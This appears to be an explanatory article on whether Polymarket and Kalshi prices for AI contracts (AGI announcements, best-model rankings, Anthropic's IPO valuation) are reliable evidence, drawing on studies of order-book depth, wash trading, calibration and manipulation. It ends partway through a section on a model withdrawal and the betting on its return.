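# Are Polymarket and Kalshi odds on AI too thin to be evidence?

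## How a bet on AI becomes a quoted probability, and what the two sides say about it

A prediction market is an exchange on which people bet against one another on future events. The two biggest are Kalshi, which is overseen by the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and Polymarket, which began as an offshore exchange using cryptocurrency and now also runs a separate, regulated exchange for Americans. On both, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens by a stated date and nothing otherwise. Someone who repeatedly pays 30 cents for such contracts breaks even if the events happen 30% of the time, so traders read a price of 30 cents as a 30% probability, and journalists now do too.

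Most of the money on Polymarket and Kalshi goes to sport, but the exchanges also list contracts on AI. Traders can bet on which company will have the top model on a given date, when a new model will come out, whether OpenAI will announce artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as a person), and what Anthropic will be worth when it goes public. News reports now quote the prices of these contracts as the odds that something will happen.

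### How the price comes about

Traders, not the exchanges, set prices by posting offers to buy or sell a contract. The list of these offers, with the amount offered at each price, is the contract's order book. The gap between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell is the spread, and the price halfway between them is the midpoint. Polymarket shows the midpoint as the headline probability. If the highest offer to buy is 34 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 40 cents, the site displays 37%, even though a buyer would pay 40 cents and a seller would get 34. When the spread is wider than 10 cents, the site instead shows the price of the last trade, which may be old if the contract rarely trades.

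Every "Yes" contract has a matching "No" contract that pays $1 if the event does not happen. Together the two are always worth exactly $1, so an offer to sell "No" for 40 cents is equivalent to an offer to buy "Yes" for 60 cents.

In early November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* offered seven valuation ranges and an eighth outcome, no IPO by the end of 2027. For the leading range, $1.50–1.75 trillion, "Yes" cost 68.3 cents and "No" cost 37.3 cents. The best offer to buy "Yes" was therefore 62.7 cents (100 minus 37.3), and the headline probability of 65.5% was the midpoint between that offer and the 68.3-cent price.

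| Range | Best offer to buy "Yes" | Best offer to sell "Yes" | Displayed | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.25–1.50 trillion | 5.1¢ | 7.8¢ | 6% | $19,467 |
| $1.50–1.75 trillion | 62.7¢ | 68.3¢ | 66% | $67,976 |
| $1.75–2.00 trillion | 15¢ | 21¢ | 18% | $127,216 |
| $2.00–2.25 trillion | 3.2¢ | 11.1¢ | 7% | $52,326 |

The 18% for $1.75–2.00 trillion is less precise than the 66% above it, though it looks just as exact. Traders' offers ran from 15 to 21 cents, a slightly wider gap than for the 66% range, on a much smaller number. At $2.00–2.25 trillion the offers ran from 3.2 to 11.1 cents, so a reader can't tell from the 7% whether the chance is one in thirty or one in nine. The page also gave different figures for the leading range, with 65.5% above the chart, 66% in the list, 68% in the questions and answers (which used the buying price) and 62.8% in a paragraph of commentary. Using buying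 prices instead of midpoints raises the total for the eight ranges from about 101% to 114%.

The spread also doesn't show how much money is behind the offers. Depth is the amount it takes to move the price by a given number of points. Suppose, with invented quantities, that traders are offering 500 contracts on the $1.75–2.00 trillion range at 21 cents, 500 more at 24, and nothing else below 30. A buyer takes all 1,000 contracts for $225. The best remaining offers are 15 cents to buy and 30 cents to sell. That spread is too wide for the headline to use the midpoint, so the headline jumps from 18% to 24%, the price of the last trade. A market is thin when so small a purchase moves the price. Large offers far from the current price do little to hold it in place. For example, a sample order book in Polymarket's *Prices and Order Books* shows offers to buy more than two million contracts at one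 cent each when the last trade was at nine cents.

Exchanges and reporters most often cite volume, the total traded over a period, which counts the same money each time it changes hands. The text on the Anthropic page presented its volume of $319,365 since August 19 as evidence of "a deep pool of market participants". This is weak evidence, because two people can produce any volume by trading the same thousand contracts back and forth. Open interest, the number or value of contracts still held and awaiting settlement, does not grow when the same contracts change hands. Low volume is a sign of a thin market, but a professional trader can also leave large offers standing in a contract that hardly anyone trades.

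### Who decides that the event happened

The exchanges differ most in how they decide whether a contract pays out, a step traders call resolution. Kalshi resolves its own contracts. Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* explains that each contract's terms name a source, such as the government agency that publishes the inflation figure, and that after expiry the company applies the terms to what that source has published. *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* (Shepstone, 2026) adds that a committee of Kalshi's board can rule on unclear cases and that traders have no independent appeal.

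On Polymarket's international exchange, anyone may propose an outcome by putting up a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the proposal stands. An objection leads to a new proposal, and a second objection sends the question to UMA, a system in which holders of the UMA cryptocurrency token vote on the answer. Polymarket says disputed cases take four to six days and tells traders that a contract's written rules, not its title, determine how it resolves. According to Shepstone, about 98.5% of contracts never reach a vote. On the US exchange, Polymarket's own staff decide the outcome.

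The difference can change who gets paid. Both exchanges took bets on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026. She danced on stage and appeared to mouth lyrics. Polymarket paid "Yes" in full. Kalshi judged the outcome too ambiguous to call and paid out at the last traded price, 26 cents for "Yes" and 74 for "No".

### From the exchange to the news

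Yahoo Finance adopted Polymarket's data in November 2025, and CNN and CNBC signed deals with Kalshi the next month. Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025) attributed such deals to newsrooms' search for wider audiences and licensing revenue. Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, chose Polymarket. CBS had joined them by October 2026, according to Zhang's *CBS Touts Integration of Kalshi, Their “Prediction Market Sponsor,” Into Election Coverage* (2026).

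Rupar and Legum (2026), in *How Kalshi infects the news*, counted at least 115 CNN segments based on Kalshi odds in about seven months, and 58 CNBC articles that did little more than announce that a Kalshi market existed. CNBC owns a small stake in Kalshi and earns money when a viewer becomes a customer, but it did not mention this in at least 22 pieces that touched on Kalshi. Two of those pieces, from June 2026, were about AI. One gave traders' odds on how soon Anthropic would restore access to a model, and the other covered the timing of OpenAI's stock market listing.

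A market price on AI can become news almost unchanged. On October 10, 2026, Polymarket posted on X that there was a "6% chance the AI bubble bursts by end of year." The same day, 24/7 Wall St. ran the headline *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). The article told investors that the figure carried weight because it reflected "actual dollars at risk", but did not say how many dollars or what would count as a burst. It also turned the 6% into a 94% chance that "the AI trade holds", which follows only if the contract's definition of a burst covers every way AI investments could fall. The Information, a technology news site, was more cautious when it reported that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI the following year. Its reporter wrote that the bets "may hold clues" to what people who "in theory" follow AI closely expect.

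### The case against quoting them

Critics tend to group several complaints together, but a contract can have one of these faults without the others.

One objection is that too little money is traded. *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket 'too thin' for institutional use*, an analysis by the trade publication Risk.net, found patchy trading and large price moves in contracts on financial and economic events, despite a combined volume of nearly $100 billion since the exchanges began. The analysis was not about AI. Dan Schwarz, who built Google's current internal prediction market, reviewed the AI contracts for Asterisk (2026). He found a few dozen, with $25 million in volume on which labs would have the top models, compared with $3.8 billion on wars, epidemics and similar risks. He judged the AI markets "too low-quality to be useful to anyone making a decision", though more because of how they are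 built than because of their size. To show the danger of small markets, he cites Kalshi's early COVID contracts, which averaged $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron wave hit, one of them put the chance of German cases passing a threshold at 3%, and cases later passed it.

This complaint has force because thin trading weakens the incentive that is supposed to keep prices accurate. In the invented order book above, an expert who is sure that the true chance is 25% can buy 500 contracts at 21 cents and 500 at 24 cents, for an expected profit of $25, which is too little to persuade most experts to read a company's share prospectus.

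Critics also object to who sets the price. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026) warned news publishers that traders are unrepresentative of the public, that the markets are open to manipulation, and that odds can add foresight only when somebody trades on information that others lack. Schwarz suspects that even some high-volume contracts have few traders, each betting thousands of dollars, and outsiders often cannot check. A CNN presenter told viewers that Kalshi's 43% chance of the US acquiring part of Greenland meant that "a lot of people made bets". Rupar and Legum point out that he could not have known this, because Kalshi does not publish how many people bet. A 5-point jump might come from an employee who has seen a release schedule or from a rich enthusiast who likes the company, and readers should give the two very different weight.

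The remaining complaint is about the rules for settling contracts. In June 2026, traders on Polymarket disagreed over whether an interim agreement with Iran met a contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace, as Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*. That contract was about a thousand times the size of the Anthropic one, so more money clearly does not prevent such disputes. A lawsuit the following month alleged that people can manipulate the way Polymarket settles outcomes, according to Vigna (2026) in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*. On AI, Schwarz criticizes Kalshi's weekly "best AI" contracts. They settle on the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes between paired answers, and he reports that AI experts do not regard it as a credible measure.

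### The case for quoting them

Defenders argue that prediction markets give people a financial reason to correct wrong odds. If a contract trades at 6 cents and the true chance is 20%, anyone who knows this can buy, expect to make 14 cents on each contract, and push the price up. A columnist who is wrong by the same amount loses nothing. The idea goes back to Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that prices gather scattered knowledge better than any planner can. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, applied it to disputed claims, arguing that letting people bet on almost any of them gives those with knowledge a reason to reveal it. In 2000 he proposed using such markets to judge whether policies would deliver what was promised, a scheme he named futarchy. People with nothing to sell were enthusiastic too. In 2007 a group of scholars that included the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow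 and Daniel Kahneman argued that prediction markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making".

The chief executives put it more strongly. Shayne Coplan of Polymarket has called his product "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now", and Tarek Mansour of Kalshi speaks of "quintessential truth machines". Mansour's better argument, in Columbia Journalism Review's *Kalshi’s Tarek Mansour Wants to ‘Depolarize the Conversation’* (2026), is that with market odds next to the polls, the public is no longer "relying on a few DC operatives telling you who's going to win", because millions of people are trading on it. He was talking about the midterm elections, on which Kalshi's users had wagered more than $1.3 billion. The Anthropic contract had attracted about one four-thousandth of that, so an argument that relies on millions of traders does not automatically apply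 to it.

The claim that these markets react quickly is easier to accept. In March 2026, on news of escalation in the Iran war, Polymarket's odds of US inflation at or above 2.8% rose past 90%, long before economists would have revised their published forecasts. Defenders can also point to the markets' public record. Kalshi publishes its trades and quotes, and Polymarket's trades settle on a public blockchain, so anyone can compare old prices with what happened, as several researchers have done. Pundits seldom leave a record that can be checked this way. Schwarz recalls that in June 2025 many Middle East experts dismissed the prospect of American strikes on Iran's nuclear programme, while prediction markets put the chance at 58% for that week and the bombers were already on their way. But a single event is weak evidence that 58% was accurate, because that price would have seemed reasonable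 whether or not the strikes happened.

Some news organisations claim less for the odds than the exchanges do. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Deal With Dow Jones Brings Data to WSJ, MarketWatch, Barron's* quotes a statement in which Almar Latour, publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*, said the Polymarket deal would help readers "better interpret market sentiment". This is a weaker claim than saying the odds are accurate forecasts, because a price can reflect traders' sentiment well and still be a poor estimate of what will happen.

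Besides their obvious interest in the grander version, the exchanges have a legal one. Sport makes up 80% or more of Kalshi's trading, and more than twenty lawsuits accuse the exchanges of running illegal gambling businesses. Columbia Journalism Review argues that they need a visible supply of contracts on serious subjects to stay under the federal derivatives regulator and out of reach of state gambling law. An AI contract that a network quotes on air serves that purpose whether or not its price is reliable. Schwarz has a stake too, since he now runs a company that provides AI forecasters, a rival product.

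### The wrong questions

The blogger Scott Alexander, a long-standing advocate of prediction markets, takes a position between the two camps. He thinks the markets work but that this has mattered less than he hoped. In a January 2026 *Mantic Monday* post on Astral Codex Ten, he concluded that traders in a $6 million contract on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power had "probably converged upon the most accurate probability possible with existing knowledge". He thinks the press makes too much of insider trading, which costs other traders money but should make the price more accurate. One reason he gives for the disappointment is that the exchanges seldom offer contracts on the questions people most disagree about. His own list of such questions begins with whether the AI bubble will pop, whether scaling up present methods will lead all the way to AGI, and whether AI will be misaligned,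 or pursue aims its makers did not intend.

Schwarz reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the contracts that do exist. He notes that a week is too short a period to help a firm choose a supplier or an official choose a regulation, and concludes that the exchanges host such contracts "to serve bettors". He leaves open the possibility that better contracts could follow, because people clearly want to bet on AI.

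Alexander's questions are hard to list because some run for many years, some depend on a condition, and some have no agreed test. But by October Polymarket had a contract on the bubble. A deadline at the end of the year made it tradable but also changed the question. If the crash came in February 2027, people who had bought "Yes" would lose their bets even though they had been right about the bubble. A contract on misalignment looks difficult even with a deadline, since it is hard to think of a source that it could name to settle the outcome.

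## Does little trading make the odds inaccurate?

Most AI contracts trade very little, and the most newsworthy ones, on AGI and legislation, are among the smallest. Low volume alone doesn't make their prices wrong. Several researchers have compared prices in small and large markets with what happened, mostly in elections, and disagree about how much a market's size affects its accuracy.

### How thin the AI contracts are

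The table shows prices from spring and early summer 2026. The Polymarket figures come from *Openai Markets* and a page on the AGI contract, both run by Struct, a data company. Struct doesn't label some columns, so the daily volumes are a best guess at what those columns show. The Kalshi price comes from Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, which lists Kalshi's contracts. "Standing offers" means the total value of the offers waiting in the order book.

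| Contract | Exchange and date | Price | Volume | Standing offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Kalshi, early April | 15% | not shown | not shown |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Polymarket, April 27 | 16% | $2,630 in a day | $11,500 |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Polymarket, about June 11 | 12–13% | $78,000 since launch | $9,139 |
| US enacts AI safety bill before 2027 | Polymarket, April 27 | 27% | $5,970 in a day | $13,500 |
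| Anthropic has best AI model, end of June | Polymarket, April 27 | 43% | $2,240 in a day | $34,600 |
| Anthropic has best AI model, end of June | Polymarket, about June 11 | 85% | $1.82 million since launch | not shown |
| Meituan has best AI model, end of June | Polymarket, April 27 | 0.2% | $10,600 in a day | $74,600 |

By June, 504 people had traded Polymarket's AGI contract, at an average of about $23 a trade. The latest 25 trades in Struct's record spanned six days and totaled less than $300, and two accounts made 14 of them. Their prices ranged from about 11.5 to 13.5 cents, which suggests a spread of around two points. In mid-May, Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* showed $10 of trading in 24 hours. The contract for the year before had drawn more trading, with $358,000 in volume and 1,000 traders. Struct doesn't report open interest, so it is unclear how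 much of the $78,000 was still at stake in June.

The "best AI model" contracts are much bigger, but some of their volume is on companies with almost no chance of winning. On April 27 the busiest contracts were on Meituan, Mistral and Baidu, none of which had more than a 0.2% chance, while Anthropic and Google, the two real contenders, drew about $2,200 each. By June, traders had traded $634,000 on Alibaba, also priced near zero. Some of them may have been buying "No" at 99.8 cents for a tiny, nearly safe gain, and others may have traded only to look active. So the millions wagered on the best AI model are a poor guide to how carefully anyone has compared the leading companies.

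Kalshi lets traders bet on which company will top a coding leaderboard at the end of 2026. In August, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), nobody was bidding for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu at any price. Traders were bidding close to 60 cents for Anthropic, though a panel of eight experts put the company's chance at 35%. Anyone who trusted the panel could have sold at that price and expected to make about 25 cents a contract.

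Political contracts in general look much the same. *Building the truth machine*, an essay by a Stanford researcher working with Elliot Paschal, estimates the cost of moving the price of each political contract on the two exchanges by five points. That cost was high enough for only 1.3% of them to meet the essay's standard for use in news reports. The typical spread was more than 20% of the midpoint. The AGI contract's spread was slightly narrower, at roughly 16%. Among the Anthropic valuation ranges in November, the spread was 9% for the leading range and more than 100% for the one priced at 7%.

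### How much of the volume is real

Some of Polymarket's volume comes from wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or with partners to make a market look busy. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, looked for it in every Polymarket trade from November 2022 to October 2025. Wash traders keep opening and closing positions, but honest traders do this too, so the researchers also looked at which accounts each one traded with. They scored each account on how often it closed its positions, then repeatedly averaged that score with the scores of the accounts it traded with. Accounts that often closed positions and traded mainly with others that did the same ended up with high scores, and the researchers flagged the trades between them.

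The method flagged nearly 25% of all volume. The share peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back to about 20% that October. It also varied by subject, from 45% in sport to 17% in elections and 3% in cryptocurrency. The study has no separate figure for AI, but it shows that a small contract can be badly affected. In one on whether the Republicans would win Pennsylvania by between 1.0 and 1.5 points, three of the 453 accounts were responsible for 57% of the contracts traded.

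These are estimates, since trades alone can't prove that two accounts have the same owner. But Polymarket didn't check identities or charge fees at the time, so trading with yourself was easy, and many users had a reason to do it because they expected Polymarket to give a new cryptocurrency to its most active traders. Struct's figures suggest that Polymarket has since introduced fees, though $71 on the AGI contract's $78,000 in trades would not deter many people.

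Fake trades distort the volume figure more than the price. Yash Kanoria, who co-wrote the study, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading "doesn't add liquidity or information to the market". Two accounts passing contracts back and forth at the going price don't change that price, but they do add to the volume, which makes high volume weaker evidence that many people are trading.

### Small markets against large ones

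Small markets have a good record. *Building the truth machine* cites the economists Wolfers and Zitzewitz, who found accurate forecasts in markets with as few as 20 to 60 participants. The university-run Iowa Electronic Markets cap each trader's investment at $500. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports that the Iowa markets' prices beat the polls in 451 of 596 comparisons made more than 100 days before an election. That is impressive for so little money, although a poll measures opinion on the day and doesn't account for how it might change.

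In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang ran a much larger test, using more than 2,500 political contracts from the last five weeks of the 2024 American election campaign. PredictIt, which capped each trader at $850 per contract, got 93% right, against 78% for Kalshi and 67% for Polymarket. After adjusting for the type of event, Clinton and Huang found that contracts with more trading were no more accurate.

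The percentages count only whether a price was on the right side of 50%, so prices of 51% and 99% get the same credit when the event happens. An exchange that lists only close races and correctly prices every favourite at 60% will be right 60% of the time, while one that lists near-certain outcomes will be right close to 100% of the time. The big exchanges scored worse, but some of the gap may come from the choice of questions, because the exchanges listed different contracts.

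In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) accounted for the size of errors by using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over forecasts. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the national race, Kalshi, Polymarket and the other markets without a cap scored between 0.166 and 0.185, PredictIt scored 0.219, and three poll-based forecasting models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. PredictIt had the worst score of the markets, although it was the best exchange in Clinton and Huang's study.

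The result is less decisive than it looks because it rests on a single event. A forecaster who gave Donald Trump about a 59% chance throughout would score 0.166, and one who gave him 50% would score 0.25. If Kamala Harris had won, the ranking would have been reversed. Crane and Strumpf, who used data supplied by Kalshi, also found Kalshi ahead in all seven battleground states, but Trump won all seven, so those are not seven independent tests.

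The exception they report matters more for AI because it involves markets closer in size to the AGI contract than a presidential market is. Six days before the election, Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House districts, which drew less than $250,000 in total, or about $10,000 each. Kalshi's odds scored 0.241, barely better than saying 50% every time, while the FiveThirtyEight model scored 0.192. Betting on the model's forecasts would have made money. Twenty-four races on one night are a small sample, and the contracts were new as well as thin, so lack of money may not be the only cause.

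Crane and Strumpf's data on individual traders helps explain why a small market can be accurate or inaccurate. On Kalshi, people who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets had no relation to the politics of where they lived. Occasional traders were more partisan but hardly affected the price. This supports the marginal-trader hypothesis, an old idea that a few active and unbiased people set the price however biased everyone else is. A thin market can be accurate if it has one or two such people, but may stay wrong without them. They seem to have little reason to trade the AGI contract, because there is so little to win.

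*Building the truth machine* also notes that a market can be quiet either because its price is already right, which leaves nothing to gain by trading, or because nobody has bothered to check the price. The trading record looks the same in both cases.

The falling price of the AGI contract is a modest sign that it was not just drifting. If an announcement is equally likely on any remaining day of the year, a 16% chance on April 27 should shrink to about 13% by June 11 because less time remains. The price fell by almost exactly that much. Trading of a few dollars a day was enough to keep the price consistent with the contract's deadline, but a price that started at 5% or 40% and shrank in the same proportion would have been just as consistent.

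### Why distant contracts can stay wrong

Even a large market can misprice an event that is years away, because correcting the price ties up money until the contract ends. In early April, Kalshi's traders put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 at 44%. If a contract priced at 45% had three and a half years to go and the true chance were 30%, "No" would cost 55 cents and be worth 70 cents on average, a gain of 27%, or about 7% a year. That is more than a savings account pays, but the buyer would have a 30% chance of losing the whole stake.

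Smaller errors are not worth correcting. Suppose a safe investment pays 4% a year, or about 15% over the same period. Buying "No" at 55 cents then makes sense only if the true chance of an announcement is below 37%, and buying "Yes" at 45 cents only if it is above 52%. If the true chance is between 37% and 52%, even a trader who knew it exactly would earn more on average from the safe investment. A quoted 45% could therefore mean anything in that range, and traders' ignorance or bias could widen it further.

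For very unlikely events, nearly all the error makes the odds too high. If an event is impossible and its contract pays out in three years, buying "No" at 95 cents earns about 1.7% a year. When safe investments pay 4%, nobody should pay more than 89 cents for that "No", so "Yes" can stay at 11 cents even though the event will never happen. If the exchange pays interest on open positions, this error shrinks, and it disappears if the interest matches the safe rate. Contracts that end within a few weeks, such as the monthly ones on the best model, are hardly affected.

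Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found a pattern of this kind in real prices. He used 353 million trades on 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts to test calibration, the match between prices and how often events happen. For each subject and each length of time before the end, he fitted

log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the price,

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If *a* is zero and *b* is 1, prices can be taken at face value. If *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so that unlikely events look likelier than they are. On Kalshi, *b* averaged 0.99 in the last hour of trading and 1.32 when more than a month remained.

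A contract's subject mattered as much as the time left before it resolved. For contracts more than a month from resolving, *b* was 1.73 in politics and 0.96 in entertainment. Ignoring *a*, a 15% price at that distance corresponds to a true chance of about 5% for a political contract and about 16% for an entertainment one. Polymarket's 27% for an AI safety law would become roughly 15% if the contract followed the same pattern as other political ones. Kalshi's 44% for AGI before 2030 would hardly change, because the correction is small near 50%.

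Le's results don't show which of these corrections suits a contract on AGI. His six Kalshi subjects do not include technology, and on Polymarket he put technology launches in an "Other" group that he did not score. He also left out the thinnest contracts, those with fewer than ten trades, and the median Kalshi contract had only 47. In Kalshi's political contracts, prices in trades of more than 100 contracts were further from calibrated than prices in the smallest trades, which counts against the belief that bigger bets are better informed. The same pattern on Polymarket was too uncertain to rely on.

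### When the two exchanges disagree

Kalshi and Polymarket have often given similar odds on AGI. Late in 2025 they were at 11% and 15% for the following year, and in April 2026 they were at 15% and 16%, a few weeks apart. One might expect wider gaps if thin trading made the odds badly wrong. But the agreement is only weak support for either price, because traders on each exchange can see the other's prices.

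However, a large gap can survive. Suppose that in mid-June "Yes" on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 cost 5 cents on Kalshi, while "No" cost 87 cents on Polymarket, implying a 13% chance. Someone who bought both would pay 92 cents and seem certain to collect a dollar by the new year. But according to Solflare, Kalshi uses only OpenAI as its source for the outcome, while Polymarket's rules also allow for a consensus of credible reporting. If Polymarket decided that AGI had been announced and Kalshi decided that it had not, both bets would lose. An 8% chance of that happening would cancel the expected profit.

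The profit is also small. If $500 of "No" were available at 87 cents, the whole trade would make about $46 before fees, and the trader would need an account on each exchange. *Building the truth machine* points out more generally that outsiders find it hard to tell a pricing mistake from a difference in the rules. Often, the same event isn't on both exchanges. Of 131 decided American elections, only 70 had contracts on both, even though elections are the easiest events to define the same way.

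### The record on AI itself

None of these studies measures the accuracy of AI contracts as a group, so the arguments for and against trusting them rely mainly on evidence from elections. An AGI announcement lacks the fixed date, plentiful polls and long history of similar events that elections have. The presidential market that did well in 2024 was also exceptionally deep by the end. Nechepurenko cites research showing that the effect of a given trade on Polymarket's price fell more than tenfold over the ten months before the vote.

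The remaining evidence is anecdotal. In *Prediction markets*, a December 2025 newsletter piece, Kubinec says that OpenAI's decision to restructure as a for-profit company surprised bettors, who had given it just a 24% chance. But events priced at 24% should happen about a quarter of the time, so this was a miss only in a loose sense. Even if five out of ten such events had happened, the prices might have been right, because five or more would happen about one time in fifteen if each had a true chance of 24%. Showing that AI prices are systematically too low or too high would take dozens of resolved contracts, chosen before anyone knew the results.

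Kubinec's better evidence is two Polymarket prices that looked odd when he wrote: a 36% chance that Anthropic would be acquired by the end of 2026, and a 29% chance that OpenAI would. Few buyers could have afforded either company. The cost of tying up money for a year can explain about four points of each price. A sceptic could have bought "No" on Anthropic for around 64 cents and, if right, made 56% in a year. Either too few people were watching the market, or the traders knew of something in the contract's rules that made a "Yes" payout more likely than it sounds.

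## Can large or informed traders set the price?

When few people watch a contract, a single trader can move its price. Whether that makes the price less accurate depends on why the trader did it. Someone who buys to make an event look likelier than it is makes the odds less accurate. A rich trader who sincerely believes in a bet may make them more or less accurate, depending on whether he is right. An insider makes the price more accurate when she buys, but takes money from people who couldn't have known what she knew. People watching the order book can't tell these cases apart, because each looks like the same large purchase.

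The most famous large bet of recent years seems to have been sincere. In 2024 a French national bet $45 million on Donald Trump through Polymarket and temporarily pushed up his odds (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026, *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*). The bettor profited when Trump won, but the win can't show whether the higher odds were more accurate at the time of the bet.

### Why a false price should return

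Suppose "Yes" on OpenAI announcing AGI trades at 13 cents, the true chance is 13%, and a trader wants newspapers to report 30%. He has to buy every contract offered below 30 cents, then keep buying from anyone willing to sell at 30. On each contract he buys at 30 cents, he loses an average of 17 cents to the seller. The longer he holds the price there, the more money he loses to the traders whose selling pushes it down.

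In Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea's 2009 model, a manipulator makes it more profitable to be well informed, so the price can be more accurate than it would have been without him.

All this requires other traders who have money, are paying attention, and have their own view of the true chance. Money is the smallest problem for the AGI contract, since a few thousand dollars would probably be enough to push its price or correct it. Attention is scarcer because so few people trade the contract each day, so a false price could easily last long enough to get into a headline.

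An independent view of the odds is the hardest condition to meet. A trader who sees the AGI price double has no poll to compare it with, and the buyer might be someone at OpenAI who knows what is coming, in which case selling to them would lose money. The best check is Kalshi's price for roughly the same event, which helps only if the manipulator hasn't moved that price too.

The theory also assumes that the manipulator stays in the market. If he buys everything offered at up to 30 cents and leaves, the best remaining offer to buy is around 12 cents and the best offer to sell is above 30. With a gap that wide, Polymarket displays the last trade, so the headline odds stay at 30%. Another trader could bring them down to 14% by offering to sell at 16 cents, but would earn nothing unless somebody bought.

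### What happened when people tried it

In 2006 Hanson, Oprea and Porter ran laboratory markets in which they gave some participants a reason to push the price up. The other participants anticipated the biased orders and discounted them, so prices stayed as accurate as before. Rhode and Strumpf studied manipulation attempts in real markets and found that prices soon recovered. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) cites both results to explain why economists have worried little about manipulation. But the laboratory made manipulation easier to correct, because everyone there traded at the same time and expected the bias.

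Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi got a less comforting result in *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025). They placed bets that randomly pushed prices up or down in 817 markets on Manifold, a play-money site, and recorded prices every hour. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible after 60 days. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, more volume, and an outside source of probabilities. Traders have less reason to correct a price when they can win only play money, so a similar push on Polymarket might fade faster. Still, the AGI contract has few traders, little volume, and hardly any outside estimates.

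Smart and colleagues simulated an election betting market to study what slows the recovery. Traders start with between $100 and $1,000 each. At every step, each trader receives a noisy reading of public opinion and combines it with their previous belief, and the price moves with the balance of buying and selling. The researchers then add a "whale", a trader with far more money and a mistaken belief. The whale shifts the price in proportion to its share of all the money in the market, multiplied by the size of its mistake. The price recovers as the other traders learn, but more slowly if they are stubborn or treat the market price as evidence.

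That recovery depends on every trader continually receiving new information about the truth. Elections nearly meet this condition because pollsters keep publishing new polls. In most weeks there is no comparable news about whether OpenAI will announce AGI, so traders have little information except the price, and someone with $10,000 would count as a whale.

### From a false price to a headline

Somebody who moves a price to mislead the public also needs people to see the new price. In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) matched 173.7 million Polymarket trades from 2024 and 2025 with 6,990 news articles. They found 1,582 sentences that quoted market odds and linked 918 of them to a particular contract. They then identified 44,976 price moves of at least five points with heavily one-sided trading, and checked how often journalists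 cited each market over the next three days.

Journalists cited a market about a third more often after such a move than at comparable times. A single piece of news can both move the odds and prompt articles about them, so this doesn't show that traders can buy coverage. A market's existing prominence predicted citations far better than the size of the move did.

Ibrahim and Zaki also estimated how much trading money lies behind each cited move. They took the cost of moving a price five points and divided it by the share of such moves that journalists cite within a week. If a move took $20,000 and journalists cited one in 40, for example, the result would be $800,000. Their estimate was about $700,000 to $1 million for obscure and prominent markets alike, because journalists seldom cite the markets that are cheap to move. They conclude that the main danger is in a small set of prominent markets,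 where a seven-figure sum is too much for most traders but affordable for anyone with a large stake in what the odds show.

AI contracts may be an exception to this pattern. The AGI contract is very cheap to move, yet The Information has quoted odds on the same question. A manipulator can also post a screenshot himself rather than wait for a journalist to notice. The $700,000 is an average across many markets, and a contract with a small order book and a dramatic title could cost far less to manipulate.

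### Changing the outcome instead

Some traders have found it easier to change a contract's result than its odds. In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that paid out if Bitcoin ended a five-minute period higher than it began. Dai and colleagues found that large Bitcoin orders then began arriving on Binance, the biggest cryptocurrency exchange, in the last ten seconds of each period. The orders moved Bitcoin's price, and part of that move reversed soon afterward.

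In normal periods, a side with at least a 90% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time. That rose to 34% when an unusually large late push went against it. The researchers identified 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, that made $8.2 million in two months from the periods with the largest pushes. In August Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, which it soon calculated over 60 seconds, and the profits almost disappeared.

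The study covers only Bitcoin, so it doesn't show that anyone has done this with an AI contract, but the opportunity exists. Anyone who holds a "best AI model" contract has a reason to vote on Arena for the company they bet on. Contracts on release dates are even more exposed, because the company that makes the model chooses the date.

### The Claude Fable 5 jump

In June 2026 the price of an AI contract moved in a way that raises suspicion. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5, on June 9. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on it, and the company withdrew it for everyone, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Traders on both exchanges soon bet on when it would return.

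The Polymarket prices below come from CryptoSlate's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026), Polymarket Explorer's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 31?*, and Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* and *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 3?*. The Kalshi prices come from a Kalshi news post.

| Date | Event | Odds of a return |
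|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 | |
| June 15 | | Polymarket: 78.5% by July 1 |
| About June 17 | | Kalshi: 57% before July 1, 67% before July 10, 75% before July 17 |
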